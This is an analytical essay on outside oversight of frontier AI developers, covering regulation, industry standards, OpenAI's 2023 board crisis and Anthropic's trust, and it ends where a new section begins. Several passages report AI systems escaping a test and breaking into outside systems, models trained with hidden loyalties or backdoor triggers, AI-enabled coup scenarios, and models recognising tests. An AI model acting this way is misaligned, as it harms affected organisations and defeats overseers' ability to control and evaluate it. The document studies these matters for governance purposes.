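# Outside oversight of frontier AI developers: regulation, industry standards and public pressure

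## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and why outsiders are proposed

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies can afford to do this. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. All five, along with the chip maker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Competitors whose models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, are just over four months behind, according to a Mozilla estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

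Outside oversight means that people whom a developer does not appoint and cannot dismiss check its decisions. The United States has little of it so far, and for most purposes the people who check a developer's decisions still work for the developer. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the federal government mostly favours voluntary safeguards, several bipartisan bills have not passed Congress, and a handful of states have acted on their own. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028.

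### What the companies decide

Boards and chief executives decide what to train and how far to develop it. Anthropic has told prospective investors that its models sometimes develop unexpected skills in training and that these may go unnoticed until after release, according to the Hindustan Times article *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Executives also decide when to start using a model inside the company, when to sell it and to whom, and which safeguards to build around it, such as filters against dangerous requests or security against theft.

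How a developer chooses to use AI internally can affect other organisations, as happened with an OpenAI test in July 2026. The company was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents got past the limits of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that they also reached systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments.

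In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of building AI depend on what developers do and are not fixed. He says that whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model, in his view, depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer is "willing (or required)" to hold it back. If he is right, the size of the risk depends partly on company policy, and it makes sense to ask who else should have a say in that policy.

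### Three mechanisms and their levers

Governments regulate through binding law, which they enforce with legal penalties. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an authority can penalise a developer by publishing its violations, fining it, barring it from the market, or withdrawing its licence if the law requires one.

An industry-wide standard is a safety practice that competing developers agree to follow, whether or not the law requires it. Each company accepts restrictions because its rivals accept the same ones, and a company that cheats can expect the others to stop complying too. A safety framework, by contrast, is a single developer's policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises, and the developer can rewrite it on its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now planning a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier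 AI (SAFA), to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Whether SAFA would count as outside oversight depends on who hires and fires its staff. Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. The Center for AI Safety notes that a lawsuit already accuses four developers of colluding in this way.

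Public pressure is the influence that staff, customers, investors, campaigners, the press and voters have on developers and lawmakers. It works because developers can lose researchers, customers and their reputations, and politicians can lose their seats. Voters have no direct power over a company, so their pressure reaches it only if lawmakers act.

### Harm to people outside the company

In economics, a negative externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in a transaction. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river. An AI model could also create this kind of cost, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

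Suppose a firm worth $1tn can release a model now or after some months of further testing. Early release earns it an extra $2bn and adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $5tn of damage. (These figures are illustrative; nobody knows the real ones.) The firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own sum comes out differently from everyone's taken together:

| | The firm's account | Society's account |
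|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $2bn | $2bn |
| Expected loss | 1/1,000 × $1tn = $1bn | 1/1,000 × $5tn = $5bn |
| Net result | +$1bn | −$3bn |

The firm releases early, as it would at any accident risk below 1 in 500, where its expected loss reaches $2bn. Society as a whole gains from early release only if the risk is below 1 in 2,500. When the risk is between those two levels, a firm acting in its own interest, without malice or miscalculation, takes a gamble that is bad for everyone else.

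Suing the firm afterwards does not fix this, because a court can award $5tn but collect only $1tn. Insurance might, because an insurer that covered the whole loss would charge at least $5bn for the policy, and the firm would wait. But Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the example, a penalty for releasing before the tests are done does work if it is payable whether or not an accident follows. The penalty must exceed $1bn to make the firm wait, or $2bn if the authority catches only half of all violations.

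The $1tn figure is plausible. CBS News puts Anthropic's expected valuation above that, and Hindustan Times, drawing on Reuters, puts it at about $2tn. At $2tn, the firm in the example would exactly break even, so by this arithmetic a company is more careful when it is worth more.

The table leaves out the benefit to users. If they gain more than $3bn from having the model early, release is the right choice for society too, and an overseer who blocks it does harm. This is a serious possibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Executives also live in the same world as everyone else and may care about more than the share price. So the example shows that a firm's interest can differ from the public's, but not which real releases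 were mistakes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. That trade may be right, but the people who suffer the bad things are not the ones deciding to make it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) raises a separate complaint about concentrated power, that nobody elected Altman to decide.

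### What only the developer can see

To check the odds in the example, an outsider would have to ask the firm for them. The policy researcher Miles Brundage (2026), formerly of OpenAI, and his co-authors argue that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. They note that consumer products, company accounts and the food supply all face more rigorous checks than AI does.

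Customers can try a finished model, but they learn little from it about how the company trained it, what went wrong in testing, or which earlier version the company kept for itself. The developer has those records, as well as its spending figures, and a commercial reason to present them all favorably. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July, but its draft prospectus did not include a figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times. Without a common method of counting, outsiders can hardly tell whether 6% is a lot.

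Anthropic concedes in the same prospectus that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits how far the company itself can assess them. An outside evaluator would have the same problem even with better access, but it could report how weak the evidence is without having a product to sell.

### Why a developer may not wait alone

The example changes if a rival has an equally dangerous model and will release it whatever the first firm does. Assuming an attacker needs only one such model, two releases are no riskier than one. If the first firm waits, the 1-in-1,000 chance remains, society's expected loss is still $5bn, and the firm has given up $2bn. Even a firm that counted all damage to strangers as its own would see no point in waiting. The $5bn expected loss would disappear if both firms waited, but neither can bring that about alone.

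The argument that rivals "would do it anyway" assumes that a rival's release would create the same risk the firm avoids by waiting. That is fair when the danger is attackers looking for a tool, who could use either model. But if the danger is that a model escapes from its own developer's computers, each release adds its own 1-in-1,000 chance, and a firm that waits reduces the world's expected loss by $5bn. The argument is therefore a poor one about a company's own accidents, though developers have reason to use it there too.

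Some evidence suggests that frontier AI developers feel competitive pressure. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of three rival laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei, have each published a plan for some kind of common check on developers. All three plans include independent testing and an American-led body, but they differ on Washington's role.

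Requests of this kind deserve some skepticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety worries are sincere but that commercial considerations are also a major factor, because cheaper open models threaten the companies' position. A rule that reduces the risk may also protect the leading company, which is a reason for someone else to write it.

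The competition argument supports a rule shared by competing developers, whether set by law or by agreement, far better than it supports a promise by one company. It also suggests that a national rule has limits, since developers abroad can compete without being bound by it.

### The case against outsiders

The people who understand a frontier model best are mostly those who built it. *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, argues that if a legislature tried to prescribe every technical safeguard, its rules could become obsolete almost at once. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Within four years, he writes, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law drafted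 at the start of that period would have described a different technology. Voluntary rules can be changed quickly, which is part of their appeal for writers such as Londono (2026), whose *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the White House accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

These are good objections to a detailed statute, but weaker objections to oversight in general. If insiders know more, an overseer can require them to disclose it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers do this by setting clear standards for what companies must publish, which would draw on industry's expertise without letting industry make the decision. If rules become outdated, a law can name a body to update them. OpenAI itself asks for institutions that update their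 standards as evidence comes in, in *a blueprint for a federal framework*. However, making rules easier to change also makes them easier to weaken.

The objection that outsiders have interests of their own is harder to answer. Working outside a developer is not enough to make someone impartial. An official who is blamed for disasters but never for delays will tend to delay. The officials now in charge in Washington seem to lean the other way. Austin quotes one at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency that is investigating several developers: "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." An overseer who wants the industry to go faster is unlikely to correct the mistake in the example, and may make it worse. Other outsiders also have reasons to shade their judgements, since an auditor wants the next contract and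 a campaign group wants donations. Overseers can also come to favour the interests of those they oversee, which is known as regulatory capture. This can happen without corruption, through long acquaintance and a shared view of the problem.

### Standards, incentives, evidence and accountability

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, a June 2025 post, Brundage breaks the governance of frontier AI into three requirements. The first is standards, by which he means a detailed and agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough. The second is incentives for developers to meet those standards. The third is evidence that they do, which can come from published information, outside assessment, or employees who are legally protected when they report wrongdoing.

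Standards, evidence and incentives are of limited use separately. A company can benefit from lying about meeting a strict standard if there is no evidence to check its claim against. Even when there is evidence, management can ignore it without an incentive to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology has made this point about outside testers, arguing that they cannot change what companies do without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

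The incentives need not all come from government. Brundage prefers a federal law with fines for violators, but he also lists insurers that charge careful developers less, investors who check safety before they lend, and government departments or companies that buy only from developers who meet the standard. He favors several independent sources of demand, partly because they make capture harder.

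In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed a similar scheme. Its three building blocks closely match standards, evidence and incentives: a process for setting standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance. The group called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be sufficient. It was wary of the strongest tool, a government licence to develop or deploy a model, which it judged warranted only for the highest-risk activities and potentially too burdensome for the systems of the day. At the time, the group did not think that deployed models yet had the severely dangerous capabilities it feared.

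Brundage says his triad is not exhaustive and leaves out, among other things, technical safety research and the tracking of advanced computer chips. The objection about outsiders' interests suggests adding accountability, meaning whom the overseer answers to and who can correct it. An agency normally answers to a legislature and the courts. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who say that when a president acts by informal pressure and negotiation instead, the result is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. An industry body answers to its members unless someone else supervises it. SAFA's founders say they have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Austin replies that FINRA works only because a government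 agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and that SAFA would have no such supervisor.

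## Concentrated decisions: OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to create accountability inside the company. They gave power over the board of directors to people with no financial stake in the business, so that someone other than investors could overrule the chief executive. This is a form of self-regulation, in which a company writes, monitors and enforces its own rules. OpenAI's version failed publicly in November 2023. Anthropic's has not yet faced a comparable test, and the company altered it before listing its shares in November 2026.

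Both structures reflect a worry about power, which is separate from the worry about accidents. A few unelected executives decide what to build and release, and everyone else lives with the result. That would be a problem even if the executives were careful and honest, because the people affected could not remove them if that changed. Executives today also need hundreds of skilled staff, any of whom can object, resign or go to the press. AI may make the problem worse by doing the work of these staff, which would leave fewer people able to refuse.

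### What the founders said about control

In September 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, were arguing over who would control a proposed for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work. Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever answered that it was still a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how it connected to his political goals. The exchange became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

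Altman made a similar point about himself at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, saying that nobody should trust any one person here and that the board's power to fire him was important. Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied that no one had and gave this as a reason for regulation.

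These remarks are easy to overinterpret, because Sutskever was in the middle of a negotiation and an executive who admits to having too much power also makes himself sound trustworthy. Most people are not alarmed that the heads of drug companies are unelected, but a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, under laws that elected politicians wrote. The real complaint about AI executives is therefore that no elected body has authority over most of their decisions. If one did, it would matter much less that the executives are unelected.

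### If AI replaces the people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take the worry about staff to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They consider heads of state and military officers as well as company executives. Applied to a company, the argument has roughly four steps:

1. Anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse.
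2. Advanced AI could do their work, and the leaders of an institution could make it loyal to themselves.
3. A few insiders could train a hidden loyalty into an AI model. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and governments and armies might then deploy the results without knowing.
4. A small group could also keep the best capabilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design for itself.

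The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 supports the claim about cooperation. The hardliners who led it included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they failed partly because their own forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

AI has only begun to replace Anthropic's staff. Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code, and it also designs experiments, evaluates new models and carries out safety audits, according to the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Yet Anthropic still employed about 5,300 people at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. An engineer who no longer types much code can still notice a bad decision and threaten to leave over it. That threat loses its force only when the company could carry on without her, and the share of code written by AI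 is a poor measure of whether it could.

A plotter needs AI systems that reliably do what he wants, and the agents that got out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 suggest that developers cannot yet count on this. This unreliability is a kind of protection, but the research that makes AI safer to use would also remove it.

Hidden loyalties are more plausible than they may sound. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave badly when they met a trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. Four teams is a small sample, and the planted goal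 had nothing to do with seizing power. Still, the result suggests that an auditor with a customer's access could miss a hidden loyalty that one with an employee's access would find.

Exclusive access currently looks like the weakest step, because several developers have models of similar ability and Mozilla estimates that downloadable models are only about four months behind. A company that automated its own research first might pull further ahead, but nobody knows by how much.

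A company coup is speculative because it needs most of these things to happen together. A more modest worry is that if a developer can run with a tenth of its present staff, it will have a tenth as many people to refuse an ordinary bad decision, such as releasing a model before the tests are done. This could happen without any hidden loyalty or conspiracy.

### Five days in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board had almost everything an internal overseer could want. The nonprofit controlled the business that made ChatGPT. Its directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. They owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity and had no comparable duty to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13bn but had no board seat.

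Six directors remained by that autumn. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever gave the three outsiders the fourth vote they needed to act.

On Friday 17 November the four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

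On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. The chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or the company's safety practices. On Sunday Altman returned to the office to negotiate, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

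On Monday employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate the two men and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

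Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, under a board chaired by the software executive Bret Taylor, with D'Angelo and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers as the other members. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff, who held valuable shares in the company.

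No court overruled the directors, and their legal powers were the same on Tuesday as on Friday, but they could not keep the company together. In their letter, staff accused the directors of having told executives that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. That position may have been legally defensible. In practice, the researchers would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, which answers to ordinary shareholders, leaving the nonprofit in charge of very little. Microsoft's offer of jobs mattered a great deal because it let hundreds of people threaten to resign without much risk to themselves.

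The episode complicates the view that staff can act as a safeguard, because more than nine in ten employees refused to go along with a decision by the board that was meant to oversee the company. They had their own money at stake, but they also had little reason to support the board, which gave almost no explanation of what Altman had done. If the board had set out its evidence, it might have kept some employees on its side, though it might equally have lost anyway.

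### What the review settled

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and had found a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Altman rejoined the board on the day of the announcement.

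OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions. The directors who received the full report also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

Toner gave a different account on the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts may be true. The directors may not have objected to any particular product but still concluded that they could not oversee safety using information from Altman, whom they did not believe. If so, the dispute was about the reliability of the board's information, and a board with its own sources inside the company would have been in a much stronger position.

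Some of this came up again in 2026, when former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but its verdict dealt with his claims against the company and did not settle whether the board was right to act.

### Toner and McCauley's case against self-governance

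In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that AI firms must not govern themselves. They said they had joined OpenAI's board cautiously optimistic about its structure, but had concluded from experience that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They cited Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior staff who worked on safety. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, wrote that almost half of the company's safety researchers had left since the change of board.

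The two former directors wanted governments to intervene with measures such as transparency requirements and incident tracking. But they warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect large ones, and that policymakers would need to stay independent of the leading developers.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They relied heavily on the WilmerHale review, which they said rejected the idea that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that they had found him forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They agreed that government regulation was essential.

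Most of the reply is about whether Altman deserved to lose his job, so it does not answer the larger argument. Even if Taylor and Summers are right about him, a board with full legal authority made a decision that it could not sustain for even a week. But Toner and McCauley were generalising from a single failure, by a board that explained itself badly, and they had been on the losing side of the dispute. One case can show that an internal check may collapse under commercial pressure, but not that every such check will.

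### OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure to raise more money, and in December it announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the business. It needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because state attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

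OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can veto major transactions, as Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard University explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

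The attorneys general attached conditions before they agreed not to object. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, though he can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

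Fried doubts that this would work much better than the old arrangement. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that its members are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were. When he and Reiter wrote in May 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the Delaware terms gave OpenAI a year to seat a second one who did not. A committee made up largely of company directors is an odd choice to overrule the company. Fried also thinks that if the agreement made a stock-market listing difficult, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen it.

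The attorneys general are the part of this arrangement that counts as outside oversight. Voters in both states can appoint or dismiss them, while OpenAI cannot, and they won real concessions from the company. Their leverage was greatest while OpenAI needed their consent, though. They can still go to court if the company breaks its promises, but a state charity regulator has no particular expertise in judging whether a model is safe to release.

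### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's customers and investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023) that a repeat was possible.

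Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the reasoning in terms of externalities: the public has no contract with the company under which it could make demands, and ordinary company law makes directors answer only to shareholders. A public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public, but nobody can remove them for failing to. The Trust was supposed to give them an incentive to do so.

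Anthropic's trust elects directors through a special class of share, Class T, which has almost no economic value. In the original design, the trustees chose one of five directors at first, then two and finally three. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, sets out the other terms. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company. They serve one-year terms and can request information from the company, which may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

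The trustees cannot stop a release or dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can replace directors, who could then do either. This makes the Trust slower than OpenAI's old board and probably less likely to set off a sudden crisis, but the trustees would need to see a problem coming some time in advance.

A large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement, and the required majority grew over time. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong, while critics saw it as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The site later obtained the company's charter and reported in another post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*,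 that changing the Trust's rights in the charter also required the approval of three-quarters of the board. Once the trustees had chosen three of the five directors, the other two could not approve such a change on their own. But the Trust's governing agreement remained secret and might have contained another way for shareholders to override the trustees.

Fried thinks the override is the best feature of the design. He and Reiter compare it with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 after agreeing to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20bn and $26bn in the following months, though the directors may not have caused all of that fall. Unilever then gave the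 partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried argues that guardians whom investors can remove will back off before a conflict goes that far, and so will keep some influence.

This is a good argument about how to keep a company stable, but it has a weakness as an argument about protecting the public. The trustees would have most reason to back off when safety is expensive for investors, which is when they are most needed.

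### What changed before the share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3bn, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*. In the months before, the company changed who controls it. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, its seven co-founders now share a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast it. Buyers of ordinary shares therefore cannot outvote the co-founders on those matters.

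The board has seven seats. On paper the Trust elects the directors in four of them, but one of the four is a special case. The prospectus gives the following division, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*:

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust | None from the founders |
| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority | None from the Trust |
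| 1 | The Trust nominates | A board committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to appointment or removal |

If the trustees wanted a new chief executive and the founders did not, each side could fill its three seats with people who agreed with it. The seventh director would then decide, and because neither side could replace that person alone, the outcome would depend on who held the seat when the dispute began. Under the 2023 design, the trustees would have had a majority without needing anyone else's consent.

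Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. The Trust's formal control of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that limits the Trust.

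Fried said in DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. The power to override the Trust has also moved to different people. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and the Trust will have its full authority only when enough founders have left. Under that arrangement, staff would have a formal version of the vote that OpenAI's employees had to improvise in 2023, and they might also use it to side with the company's leaders.

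Anthropic argues that founder control protects the mission from the stock market. The filing describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument has some merit. A company worth $2tn will face enormous pressure to grow. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the prospectus warns investors that the mission may cost them money. If the alternative is control by fund managers, a person worried about safety might well prefer the founders.

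But protection from investors does not make a company accountable to the public. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, told DT Next that the founders are ultimately accountable to themselves. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and to bend to neither business nor political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise may be sincere, and Amodei has elsewhere asked for regulation. Still, political pressure includes pressure from elected governments. Seven people also hold a voting majority, and although it will eventually lapse, this is close to the situation he called uncomfortable a year earlier.

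### Could better-insulated insiders be enough?

One way to make insiders less dependent on the chief executive, Caputo proposes, is to borrow protections from independent government agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on its securities. OpenAI's safety advisory group had no such protection when Caputo wrote in October 2024. The company's leadership appointed its members, who changed every year. The board relied on the group to learn about dangerous capabilities, so the directors were supposed to check the chief executive using information from people he had chosen.

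Caputo proposes that the board approve appointments to the safety teams, protect their members from dismissal, and set money aside to pay them whatever happens to the business. This looks worth doing because it deals directly with the problem of evidence that seems to have caused the board's failure in 2023, and it could be cheap by a frontier developer's standards. The arrangement would slow some decisions, and safety staff would sometimes be wrong.

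Congress gave the Federal Reserve its independence by law, and a president who dislikes interest rates cannot repeal that law by himself. The comparison fails on this point because a company can usually rewrite its own safety policy. Caputo accepts that outside regulation would still be necessary even if developers adopted all his suggestions.

Meta uses a different model, an Oversight Board of outside experts who rule on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. The company began setting it up in 2019. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend something similar for AI. Both men sit on the Board and have an interest in its reputation, but their requirements are sensible: funding that the company cannot withdraw, fixed terms, members who choose their own colleagues, external standards, and published decisions with reasons. Anthropic's Trust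 does badly on several of these. Its agreement is not public, its members serve one-year terms, and they do not publish reasoned rulings. OpenAI's board might also have fared better in 2023 if it had routinely explained its decisions.

The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 non-binding recommendations to Meta. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record, but on small questions. The binding decisions concern whether a post stays up, and losing one does Meta almost no harm. The Board had no power to stop Meta from ending its American fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. Three months later, the Board criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure.

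A frontier AI developer's important decisions resemble the change of policy much more than the disputed posts. They are few, each may be worth billions of dollars, and a release can be impossible to undo once others have copied the model. No company has yet given a body like the Oversight Board binding power over a decision that large.

Once AI developers list on the stock market, their investors will also have an interest in what happens inside them. Zhang argues in The Korea Times that investors could push for safety, and that securities law could require managers to assess their AI safety controls and have independent auditors check them, as American law has required for financial controls since 2002. Investors would benefit from knowing more, but their losses are limited to the value of their shares, as the firm's losses were limited in the earlier example. At Anthropic, they also could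 not outvote the founders.

Even a perfectly insulated safety committee would bind only its own company, and rivals could still release similar models. Insiders whom nobody can dismiss are also protected both from an impatient chief executive and from anyone who might correct an honest mistake. Independent agencies have the same problem, and the usual answer is that Congress can rewrite their powers and courts can overturn their decisions. A developer that wanted an equivalent check would have to let someone outside the company overrule its overseers, and it would then no longer be regulating itself.

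## Voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

A company's safeguards bind only itself, a problem competitors can get around by making the same promises. AI developers have done this several times since 2023, most notably to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Neither set of promises included a penalty for breaking them. The developers also wrote most of the details themselves, in documents they could later rewrite, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its potentially most burdensome promise.

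### Promises in Washington and Seoul

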